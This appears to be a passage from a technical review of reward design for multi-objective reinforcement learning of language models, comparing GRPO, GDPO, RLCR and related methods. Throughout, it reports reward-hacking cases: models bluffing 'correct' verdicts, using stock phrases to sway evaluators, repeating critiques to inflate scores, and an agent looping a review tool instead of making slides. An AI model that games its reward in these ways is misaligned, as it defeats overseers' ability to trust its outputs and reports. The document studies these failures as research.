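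*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two rewards in a longer process. The model solves a problem, judges its solution, and tries again if the verdict is "incorrect". In one version of the training, each solution earns +1 or −1 for being right or wrong, and each verdict earns +1 or −1 for matching the truth. The training doesn't credit a verdict's reward to the solution before it, so an obviously wrong solution isn't reinforced for being easy to judge.

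The method has other safeguards. It compares each step only with steps that follow the same history of rewards, so a verdict on a wrong solution is compared with other verdicts on wrong solutions. A KL penalty keeps the policy near a fine-tuned starting model. The fine-tuning examples contained failed attempts, but the training covered only the verdicts and the final, correct solution, so it did not teach the model to imitate the failures.

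Ma and colleagues also tried rewarding the whole trajectory only for its last answer, which removes the grading reward. They found that separate rewards helped intermediate steps most, which might suit weaker models, while the single reward gave steadier gains on stronger ones. They credit their best-known result, a rise from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to fine-tuning on about 3,100 examples before reinforcement learning, so it isn't evidence for either kind of reward.

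### Is a middling score a safe bet?

The explanation of the "safe bet" has a mathematical problem. Let p be the grader's own probability that a solution is right. Without the threshold, a score v earns 1 − |v − y|, which on average is

$$p\,v + (1-p)(1-v) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,v.$$

The expected reward is linear in v, so the best score is 1 if p is above one half and 0 if it is below. A score of 0.5 always earns 0.5, while the better extreme earns more on average unless p is exactly one half. Scoring 0.5 avoids large errors, but GRPO raises the average reward regardless of risk.

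A squared-error reward, 1 − (v − y)², is instead highest on average at v = p, so the grader does best by reporting its true probability. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and the loss (v − y)² is the Brier score. The table shows what a grader would earn on average for a solution that is right with probability 0.7.

| Scoring rule | Score of 0.5 | Score of 0.7 | Score of 1 |
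|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Squared error | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Absolute error with the 0.2 threshold | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

Under absolute error, training can leave a grader giving middling scores only when it cannot tell right from wrong. Given one right and one wrong solution in random order, such a grader sees a 0.5 probability that each is right, so every score has the same expected reward. The threshold breaks this tie by giving no reward for middling scores. That probably explains why it helps, although being indifferent between scores is a different problem from preferring safe ones.

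The threshold makes the grader's scores more decisive but less calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy less closely. A grader trained this way should give the same top score to a solution it estimates is 51% likely to be right and to one it estimates is 99% likely. Absolute error also pushes scores to the extremes, so the alternative that would preserve calibration is squared error. The loss of calibration matters for V1 because its procedure for choosing among solutions treats a large gap between two scores as a sign of confidence, and this reward gives the grader no reason to make the gap reflect confidence.

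### Rewarding answers and honest confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the squared error to train a model that writes an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their reward, called RLCR, is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

Both parts belong to one response, so here the reward for confidence does reach the answer. Damani and colleagues raise the obvious worry that the model might give answers certain to be wrong, report zero confidence and collect a perfect calibration score. They prove that this cannot be the best policy. If the answer is right with probability p and the model reports q = p, the expected reward is

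$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which grows with p, while a surely wrong answer earns 0.

The guarantee depends on the weights and on the scoring rule. If the squared error counted double, an answer with probability p of being right would have an expected reward of p(2p − 1), and a deliberate error would earn more than any answer less than 50% likely to be right. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, the penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If this score is added to the correctness reward at equal weight, a deliberate error earns more on average than any answer less than about 65% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues rule it out because its penalties have no upper limit.

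The proof also assumes that the model reports its true probability of being correct, which models rarely do at the start of training. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 39.7% of HotpotQA's factual questions correctly, with an average squared error of 0.53, which amounts to an average reward of about −0.13. Giving answers that were sure to be wrong, with zero confidence, would have raised the average reward to 0. Keeping the same answers and always reporting a confidence of 0.4 would have raised it further, to about +0.16, and a model can probably learn to lower its confidence faster than it can learn to answer wrongly.

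On HotpotQA, adding the confidence reward lowered accuracy only slightly, from 63.0% with training on correctness alone to 62.1% with RLCR. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other sets of questions, RLCR was slightly more accurate (56.2% against 53.9%).

The combined reward lowered accuracy more in later experiments on mathematics in *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026). Their own method asks for the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalises a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The figures are average accuracies over six benchmarks.

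| Model | Correctness only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 | 54.8 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5 | 52.1 | 56.7 |

The loss of 7.4 points on the Llama model seems to conflict with Damani and colleagues' description of the calibration term as coming "at no cost in accuracy". But their theorem describes the best policy, which a training run of limited length may not reach. Part of each update now goes towards confidence, which could slow down learning to answer. Alternatively, the errors could be deliberate, in which case they would show up as wrong answers with near-zero confidence on questions that the correctness-only model solves.

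RL-ARC recovered between a fifth and four-fifths of the lost accuracy and lowered the calibration error further. Its extra penalties make the reward highest when the model reports somewhat less than its true confidence, so the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. This bias toward underconfidence may help models that start out overconfident.

Dropping the correctness term would be much riskier. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes a comparison model trained with GRPO on the squared error alone. If such a reward also trained the answer, an answer certain to be wrong would earn as much as one certain to be right, and both would earn more than an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success.

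### When the grade is the reward

Some methods go further and replace the answer key with a model's judgement. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics without telling it which answers were right. After each solution, an evaluator received the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigned to "Yes". In the main experiment, the evaluator was the model being trained, with its current weights.

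At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in training with the true answers. When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to make a grade of "Yes" likely by writing formulaic solutions, which used phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and repeated the final answer over and over.

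The solver and evaluator did not have to share weights for this to happen, since accuracy also peaked and then declined with two frozen evaluators from other model families. Averaging the judgements of four evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, so the stock phrases must have raised the scores from several evaluators at once.

Showing the evaluator some true answers helped. Accuracy stayed stable when it saw them for 10% of the training questions and fell only slightly when it saw them for 1%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these questions anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. A more mechanical explanation is that the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes". In an invented example, persuasive phrases raise that probability from 0.9 to 0.99, which adds only about 0.1 to the reward. On a question with a known answer, the probability might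 be 0.99 for a right solution and 0.0001 for a wrong one, a difference of 9.2 in reward. One such question could then outweigh about a hundred ordinary ones. If this explanation is right, a reward limited to between 0 and 1 would need many more known answers.

### Critiques that repeat themselves

A model trained to judge others' work can also learn to exploit its reward. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to read two responses, write a critique and pick the better response. With only two options, a model can choose correctly for bad reasons, and in their tests several strong models did so in a quarter to a third of their correct choices. They therefore added a reward for critiques that made the same points as a human critic.

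The first version of the critique reward measured recall, the share of the human's points that appeared in the model's critique. The model then produced far too many points, which raised the reward but lowered benchmark scores. The next version used the F1 score, which also counts precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's. In long runs with this reward, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became excessively long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for picking the better response fell.

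A model can raise its F1 score by repeating itself if the scorer counts every repeat as a new match. Suppose the human made two points, and the model makes one of them plus two irrelevant ones. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40, below the 0.5 needed for the reward. If the model makes its matching point four times, precision rises to 4/6 and F1 to 0.57, so the critique earns the reward without containing anything new. To prevent this, the researchers instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

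They also used a correctness gate, which gives the critique bonus only when the choice is right. Removing it lowered average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 64.8% to 62.8%. With the gate, a wrong choice also loses the bonus, but a model can still increase its total reward by choosing correctly less often if it gets the bonus more often. Suppose a correct choice and the bonus are each worth 1. A model that chooses correctly 75% of the time and gets the bonus on 30% of those choices averages 0.98, while one that chooses correctly 65% of the time and gets the bonus on 90% of those choices averages 1.24.

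### Verdicts that no test can confirm

A grader can prove that a program is buggy by giving an input on which it fails, but it usually can't prove that a program is correct, because passing some tests does not rule out a bug elsewhere. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a setup in which the verdict "correct" earns a reward b without any check, while "buggy" earns r only if the model supplies a counterexample that works. The model can therefore always earn b by falsely calling a buggy program correct.

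If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, looking for a bug earns pr on average, so honesty should survive when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1.$$

One of their code models found valid counterexamples 73.5% of the time, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. They tested the rule in seven settings, with two code models, several versions of a logic puzzle, and a mathematics task where the unchecked option was "I don't know". No run above the threshold ended in collapse. Most of the runs used to locate the threshold had a single random seed, and the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters. The rule also assumes that GRPO does not divide advantages by the standard deviation, because doing so would move the threshold.

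Some runs slightly below the threshold survived too, because p can rise during training. The "race" in the title is between honest attempts improving and bluffs replacing them. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the rate the starting model would have earned. The two rewards were worth the same at first, but the lottery gave no extra reward for improvement. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the models trained with the checker stayed honest or recovered, while all nine trained with the lottery collapsed into bluffing.

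Correct programs complicate matters, because on them the unchecked verdict is right. Training on them makes "correct" more likely everywhere, including on buggy programs. The condition for a single update to increase honesty is therefore stricter:

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa.$$

Here κ is the pull from the correct programs, and p̃ is the success rate on the items where the model still gives both verdicts. The pull weakens once the model settles on its verdicts for correct programs, so runs just above the basic threshold first move towards bluffing and then recover. On code, honesty fell almost to zero before rising.

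Rewarding counterexamples too heavily can make a model call correct programs buggy. When pr/b was 2, the two code models recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs, about as many as before training. When it was 3, they recognised only 45% and 52% and called the rest buggy. Leaving correct programs out of training removed the early dip, but within 30 steps the model called every correct program buggy.

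Changing the reward during training worked better. On the harder logic puzzle, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded only answers with valid proofs, which raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77, and then switched to a reward just below the original model's threshold. In three runs, the model gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time throughout. When they used the lower reward from the start, the rate of honest verdicts fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%.

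The collapsed models retained the ability to judge. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations on the easier logic puzzle to detect whether a conclusion followed from the given facts. When they applied the classifier unchanged to ten collapsed models, it ranked a puzzle with a valid conclusion above one with an invalid conclusion in 92% to 99% of comparisons, even though the models now answered that nearly all of the conclusions were valid.

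## How does adding rewards together hide a failing aim?

Suppose again that a correct answer earns 1 and an accurate grade earns another 1. A right answer with a wrong grade totals 1, and so does a blank page that the model correctly grades as wrong. GRPO uses only the total, so it treats the two as equally good. A model can therefore keep failing at one aim without lowering the summed reward, as long as it makes up the points elsewhere.

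*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, starts with the smallest case, two trajectories and two yes-or-no rewards. If the trajectories' total rewards are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. (This calculation uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of trajectories. Dividing by the full number would give −1 and 1.) Totals of 0 and 2, or of 1 and 2, give the same advantages. So when the other trajectory meets neither aim, meeting both earns no more credit than meeting one.

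With three trajectories, the update can vanish. Suppose two have right answers but wrong grades, and the third has a wrong answer but an accurate grade. The answer rewards are (1, 1, 0), the grade rewards are (0, 0, 1), and every total is 1. All the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing about answering or grading. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRLa*, a paper on image captioning, that GRPO also cannot distinguish trajectories with the same total when rewards vary continuously. An accurate caption that leaves things out can get the same advantage as a complete one with mistakes.

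### The aim that varies most

When the totals do differ, the reward that varies most within the group has the most influence on the update. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how closely GRPO's advantage follows each reward. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_{\text{total}}},$$

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i and σ_total is that of the sum. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

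Developers choose the size of each reward, but not how much it varies between trajectories. If a share p of trajectories earn a yes-or-no reward of 1, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), which is highest when p is one half. If a model solves a hard question in 1 of 16 attempts and follows a format rule in half of them, the standard deviations are 0.24 for correctness and 0.50 for format. Format then has about twice the influence of correctness, even though the two rewards are the same size.

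Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect when they trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other measured readability, and the readability reward varied more. Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. Its average readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate judge model preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time.

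Correlations between rewards matter too, because they change the number that GRPO divides by. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, write the variance of the total as

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\sigma_i\sigma_j\rho_{ij},$$

where ρ is the correlation between two rewards. Rewards that rise together increase the variance and shrink the advantages. Rewards that pull against each other do the opposite. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 give a total with a standard deviation of 1.41 if they are uncorrelated, but only 0.14 if their correlation is −0.99. GRPO then magnifies whatever difference remains ten times as much. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that noise can become a large advantage in this way. The warning is most relevant when a model is trading one aim for another, since that is when the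 rewards move in opposite directions.

A large reward can also hide these correlations. In an example by Hu and colleagues, two small rewards are almost perfectly correlated, but a third, much larger one accounts for 91% of the total variance. Their method replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, so each reward counts equally there regardless of scale.

CorrGRPO doesn't change the numerator, however. Within a group, it multiplies every GRPO advantage by the same positive number, so the large reward still mostly determines which trajectories are reinforced, and equal totals still produce no update. The multiplier changes how much each question counts relative to the others. This still seems to help. After training with seven rewards, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 51.5% on four programming benchmarks, compared with 47.3% for GRPO. Some of the gain may have little to do with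 correlations, because with a single reward the formula just stops dividing by the standard deviation.

### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) computes an advantage for each reward before adding anything up. For reward k and trajectory i, it subtracts the group's mean for that reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adds the results, with weights w if some aims matter more:

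$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}.$$

Finally, it normalises these sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Without this step, some runs failed to converge. Ichihara and colleagues had proposed normalising each reward separately a few months earlier, without the batch step. In their translation task, their method raised Llama's accuracy score slightly, to 0.66, and the judge preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time.

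In the two-trajectory example, totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41 before the batch step, twice as much as totals of 0 and 1. A group of four shows another difference. (The standard deviations here divide by the number of trajectories, as in the earlier tables.)

| Trajectory | Answer | Grade | GRPO advantage | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | wrong | +0.58 | +0.73 |
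| B | wrong | accurate | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | wrong | accurate | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| D | wrong | wrong | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Separate normalisation gives A more credit because right answers were rarer in this group than accurate grades. If accurate grades had been rarer, they would have received more credit.

Normalising each reward separately doesn't produce a training signal for the group with three equal totals, although Liu and colleagues write that it would. When two rewards always add up to the same number, one goes up exactly as much as the other goes down. They have the same standard deviation, so their separate advantages are non-zero but cancel when added with equal weights. Unequal weights would break the tie, but they would also do so under GRPO. With three or more rewards, separate normalisation can give different advantages to responses with equal totals.

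The first test was tool calling. One reward, between −3 and 3, scored how well the model chose functions and arguments, and another, 0 or 1, scored whether it followed an output format. The figures are averages over five training runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, tested on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
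| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. A likely reason is that differences in format stayed small beside a correctness reward that spans six points, whereas ordinary GRPO magnifies them when trajectories have equal correctness scores. On the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, GDPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

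*Two is better than one* (2026) found a similar pattern with different rewards, one of which was the model's own certainty. Accuracy stayed at its peak when each reward was normalised separately, but it peaked early and then gradually fell when the rewards were simply added together.

All three training tasks in the GDPO paper (tool calling, mathematics and code) are single-turn. A tool-calling prompt can include earlier dialogue, but training scores only the next response. Accuracy on the leaderboard's multi-turn section was 2.0% with GRPO and 2.5% with GDPO, which is too low to show whether GDPO helps with long interactions.

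### Easy aims come first

In the mathematics test, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned another 1. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model that tends to write long responses, learned to shorten them well before its correctness improved. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward nearly reached its maximum in about 100 steps, while correctness fell.

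Correctness then recovered under both methods, and more so under GDPO. After about 400 steps, it began to fall again under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. The longest responses in each GRPO batch also grew sharply, although the average length reward remained nearly perfect. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline in correctness to GRPO's less accurate advantages. The decline covers only the last 100 steps of a 500-step run, though, so it is hard to tell whether it would have lasted.

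The price of brevity was highest on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy, untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |

Responses over the limit became rare, falling from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and 0.2% with GDPO for the 7B model. But every trained model solved fewer problems than before training, though GDPO's separate normalisation made the drop smaller. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gap of 3 points is about one problem. GDPO beat GRPO on all four easier benchmarks with the smallest model, but results for the two larger models were mixed.

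Giving the easy aim less weight had surprisingly little effect. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the 7B model exceeded the length limit about as rarely as before. Its responses on AIME became clearly longer only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

The rarity of some failures may explain part of this. Suppose that half of 16 sampled solutions are right and only one of the 16, a right one, is too long. With separate normalisation, that solution gets +1 for correctness and −3.87 for length, because it is the only one that breaks the length limit. Training discourages this right answer unless the weight on length is below about 0.26. Under GRPO the threshold is 0.53, so a moderate cut in the weight may not change the direction of the update there either.

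### When every aim counts the same

Normalising each reward separately stops a reward from dominating just because it varies more, but sometimes one reward should dominate. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, objects that giving all rewards equal variance removes the priority of correctness. Suppose that, of two trajectories, only the first has the right answer, but it used one more search and repeated a few more words in its queries. After normalisation, with equal weights, the first gets +0.71 for correctness, −0.71 for search count and −0.71 for repetition, a total of −0.71. Training therefore favours the wrong answer, however small the differences in searching were.

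Verma tested separate normalisation of rewards on a search agent, a 4-billion-parameter model that looks things up over several turns before answering. None of the four versions with separately normalised rewards beat a version with a single combined reward. Verma also calls the method GDPO, but it is a different algorithm from NVIDIA's and was developed separately.

These runs are weak evidence on their own. One version crashed, another ran out of memory at about step 213, and a third stopped at about step 250 without learning anything. Verma also blames correlations between the rewards, which supposedly make the separate advantages cancel. That can only be partly right, because rewards that rise together reinforce each other when added. The correctness reward and the search penalty are more likely to cancel, because finding the right answer often takes more searches. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented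 Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses NVIDIA's version to train a model that searches, so the task doesn't rule out separate normalisation.

The GDPO paper's own results on code support the objection better. DeepSeek-R1-7B was first trained with two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and one for short programs that passed them all. A third reward was then added for code that ran without errors. The table gives the share of tests passed, averaged over four benchmarks.

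| Training | Two rewards | Three rewards |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.9 | 61.9 |
| GDPO | 63.4 | 62.0 |

With the third reward, GDPO no longer passed more tests than GRPO. It still produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses, so it balanced the aims better, but partly by doing less well on the main one. In Hu and colleagues' seven-reward experiment, GDPO's average accuracy was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for three of the four model sizes.

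Weighting correctness more heavily can partly restore its priority, but this is less reliable than it appears. A rare result on a minor aim can still produce an advantage several times larger than a common result on correctness does.

### The run that collapsed at step 1302

An earlier reward for Verma's search agent was a plain weighted sum. The agent earned points for correctness, measured by word overlap between its answer and the reference, and for grounding, meaning the use of words from the passages it had found. It lost points for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Each part counted whether or not the answer was right.

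At step 500, the agent answered an average of 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Around 88% of its answers were grounded, and it was making only about one search per question. Verma describes the reward as still rising at step 1302 while accuracy fell, but the log shows that they had diverged by step 1000 and that the run collapsed at step 1302, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1416.

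The agent made a single search per question, which suggests a simpler explanation than the book's account of an agent that searched busily to look good. Searching less avoided two of the penalties, and an agent can ground an answer in one passage even when the question needs facts from two.

Verma concludes that the structure of the reward caused the collapse, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for hacking. In a later comparison, a plain sum without a gate "survives but worse", so adding rewards this way didn't always lead to collapse. The drop in accuracy comes from a single run, and many of Verma's early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset.

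### Paying for the rest only when the answer is right

Verma's remedy is a correctness gate:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,(\text{grounding} - \text{penalties}).$$

F₁ is the overlap score, from 0 to 1, and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.73 over that range. A wrong answer with no overlap receives nothing for grounding. A half-right answer receives 31% of the secondary reward, and a fully right answer receives 73%.

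A smooth gate is useful in practice because it gives partial credit, so a response with an almost right answer can still get a higher reward for better behaviour. Keeping the reward differentiable is not a reason to make the gate smooth, because the policy gradient never differentiates the reward.

Verma reports that the gate stopped the hacking and that ungated runs did worse. It is unclear how much worse, because the best gated agent scored 30.8% in one evaluation with 500 questions per dataset and 23.1% in another, and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy.

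Liu and colleagues use an all-or-nothing version of the same idea in their conditional rewards. A short response earns the length reward only if its answer is right. They compared this with the ordinary length reward on DeepSeek-R1-7B, which solved 55.4% of AIME problems before training.

| Length reward | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For every short response | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
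| Only if the answer is right | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |

The gate and separate normalisation each added about 3 points, and together they added 7.5. Only the combination did better than the untrained model. The gate also made the weights more useful, because lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of long responses.

A gate removes the incentive to be brief on questions that the model never solves. If all 16 solutions to a question are wrong, each earns 0 for both correctness and length, so the model learns nothing from them. This is consistent with the table, where the share of responses over the limit with GDPO rose by 12.1 points on AIME but by only 1.3 points on the easier MATH benchmark.

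Verma's gate switches off penalties as well as bonuses, so an agent that gets a question completely wrong is not penalized for useless searches or malformed tool calls. For that reason, Verma later advises keeping rewards for valid format and safety on at all times in long tasks, and gating only the aims that matter after a success, such as efficiency. When successes are too rare for the gate to open, Verma suggests fine-tuning on examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

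### A separate policy for each reward

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, avoid adding the rewards at all. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and one more that learns to produce failures of any kind. All of them use the same language model, but each has its own prefix, a short sequence of learned vectors attached to the prompt. To write a token, PRISM adds up the scores that the policies give to each possible token:

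$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1.$$

Here z⁺ₖ are the scores from the policy trained on reward k, and z⁻ are those from the failure policy, which count against a token. A developer can change the weights α to emphasize format or correctness without retraining.

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same kind of tool-calling data as the GDPO paper. Accuracy has two measures here because the criteria for a correct call differ between the training data and the leaderboard.

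| Training | Correct format | Accuracy, training-style check | Accuracy, leaderboard check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewards added | 64.4 | 27.8 | 51.3 |
| GRPO, rewards multiplied | 88.2 | 33.7 | 51.0 |
| GDPO | 93.8 | 36.4 | 52.1 |
| PRISM | 95.2 | 36.2 | 53.5 |

PRISM's lead over GDPO is small, and on the leaderboard's multi-turn section all four methods scored about 18%. The difference was clearer when the researchers increased the number of rewards from one to three. Correctness stayed nearly constant with PRISM but dropped with GDPO, which further supports Verma's objection.

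When rewards are multiplied, a failure on either aim makes the product zero. Multiplying did much better than adding here, but not on science questions. With multiplied rewards, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the required format almost perfectly on an easier science benchmark (98.3%) but barely at all on the difficult GPQA set (38.0%, against 37.3% before training). With added rewards, it reached 77.5% on GPQA. If format earns credit only when the answer is right, the model gets little reward for using the format on questions it can't answer.

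PRISM's largest gains were also on science questions. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, 28.3% of PRISM's GPQA answers were both right and correctly formatted, compared with 8.7% for GDPO. Most of that gap came from format, where PRISM scored 81.3% and GDPO 26.3%, while accuracy differed by only 4.7 points. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports an 8.0-point lead in overall score, but one of the averages behind it is wrong, and the table's other figures give a lead of about 2.6 points.

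The method needs more computing power because every token requires a pass through each policy, which means four passes when there are three rewards. It also does not separate the aims completely, because the policies for the different rewards all update the same underlying model.

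## What exploits appear when a model uses tools or talks to a user over many turns?

When a long task pays a small reward at every turn, a model can collect those rewards without doing the task. *Learning to Present* (Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) used GRPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to make slide presentations. The model has at most 35 turns and can call 14 tools, for example to search the web, write an outline or create a slide. Each successful call earns 0.01 plus any change in a quality score that runs from 0 to 1. Finishing the presentation earns 0.1, and a failed call loses 0.02. One tool reviews the slides made so far and returns "success" even when there are none, so the model can earn 0.01 per call without making a slide.

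After 200 training steps, the model completed 95.8% of 48 test presentations, with an average quality of 0.72. After 300 steps, it completed none. It made two useful calls and then called the review tool on the remaining 33 turns. After 1,000 steps, it called the review tool 35 times in a row, earning 0.01 per call for a total reward of 0.35 without producing a slide.

### Why reviewing beat working

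Over a whole run, the loop was a poor choice. A finished presentation earned about 0.72 for quality and another 0.3 in bonuses, roughly three times as much. But training seems to have scored short pieces of a run, starting from points in expert demonstrations, and it used harsher penalties: −1 for a failed call and −2 for output with no readable call in it. Suppose that a new slide adds 0.10 to the quality score (a seventh of 0.72) and that the call succeeds with probability s. On average, it earns more than a review only if

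$$0.11\,s - (1-s) > 0.01,$$

which requires a success rate above 91%. With the milder penalty of 0.02, 23% would be enough. A web search adds no quality by itself, so it can at best match a review, and it does worse if it ever fails.

GRPO changes this calculation because Kumar and Arunachalam sampled only two outputs per prompt. The output with the higher reward always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however small the gap. Training should therefore favor creating a slide over reviewing once creation succeeds more than half the time, and the model at step 200 very probably succeeded that often.

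The rewards in the training log may explain why the model settled on reviewing anyway. Every minimum and maximum is a multiple of 1/16, and the highest is exactly 0, as expected if each is an average of 16 rewards of 0, −1 or −2. If so, successful calls received a reward of 0 regardless of their effect on the presentation, and the model could raise its reward only by avoiding failed calls. This would have helped at first, as the model learned to write valid calls, but would then have led it to the review tool, which cannot fail.

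| Training steps | Average reward | Presentations completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.95 | 70.8% (before training) |
| 150–199 | −0.66 | |
| 200–249 | −0.59 | 95.8% (step 200) |
| 250–299 | −0.38 | |
| 300–349 | −0.24 | 0% (step 300) |
| 500 and later | −0.08 to −0.13 | 0% (step 1,000) |

The reward curve does not show the collapse. Kumar and Arunachalam report the failure openly, but their caption for the curve still describes the rise towards zero as "meaningful policy refinement". They also mistook the variation in rewards at step 300 for healthy diversity until they tested the model.

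The reward was wrong in this case because it treated any call that ran as helpful. Kumar and Arunachalam describe their step rewards as potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged. The reward for a change in quality has that form, but the 0.01 for a successful call doesn't, since the model can collect it repeatedly without making progress. They suggest but did not test a KL penalty, more samples per prompt, and a penalty or shrinking reward for tools that only report information. A gate like Verma's, which gives secondary rewards only when the main aim succeeds, would have removed the reward for the loop. None of these changes would be enough, though, if good slides really received no reward in training.

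An agent can also satisfy a judge model without doing useful work. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), the judge checks whether an agent has repeatedly tried to fix a problem and tested the result, but an agent can pass by running the same test command several times. The remedy is a set of programmed checks for behaviour such as consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing. Each step gets −1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the agent can't collect reward from the checks themselves. Repetition is easier to detect than a tool call whose result the agent ignores. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes agents that run a search and then guess the answer from what they already know.

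### A counsellor that asks too many questions

Conversation is harder to check with rules, so developers often use a reward model trained on people's preferences to score replies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as a mental-health counsellor, using a reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists. In their multi-turn experiment, each run starts from a recorded conversation. The policy writes a reply, another language model answers as the patient, and this continues for up to four replies. The reward model scores each reply given the conversation so far, and every reply receives the mean of these scores as its reward.

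In this set-up, the reward model's score kept rising while the score on an independent test, MindEval, rose and then fell. MindEval uses ten-turn conversations with simulated patients, which a judge model rates from 1 to 6. The set-up could plausibly have resisted hacking better than training on single replies, because the reward model's input includes earlier replies. It might, for example, have given a lower score to a policy that started every reply with "Okay". Baldo and colleagues give numerical results for single-turn training, but plot the multi-turn results as curves, which they describe as similar.

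| Single-turn training | Reward-model score at the end | Best MindEval score | MindEval score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| With evolving penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |

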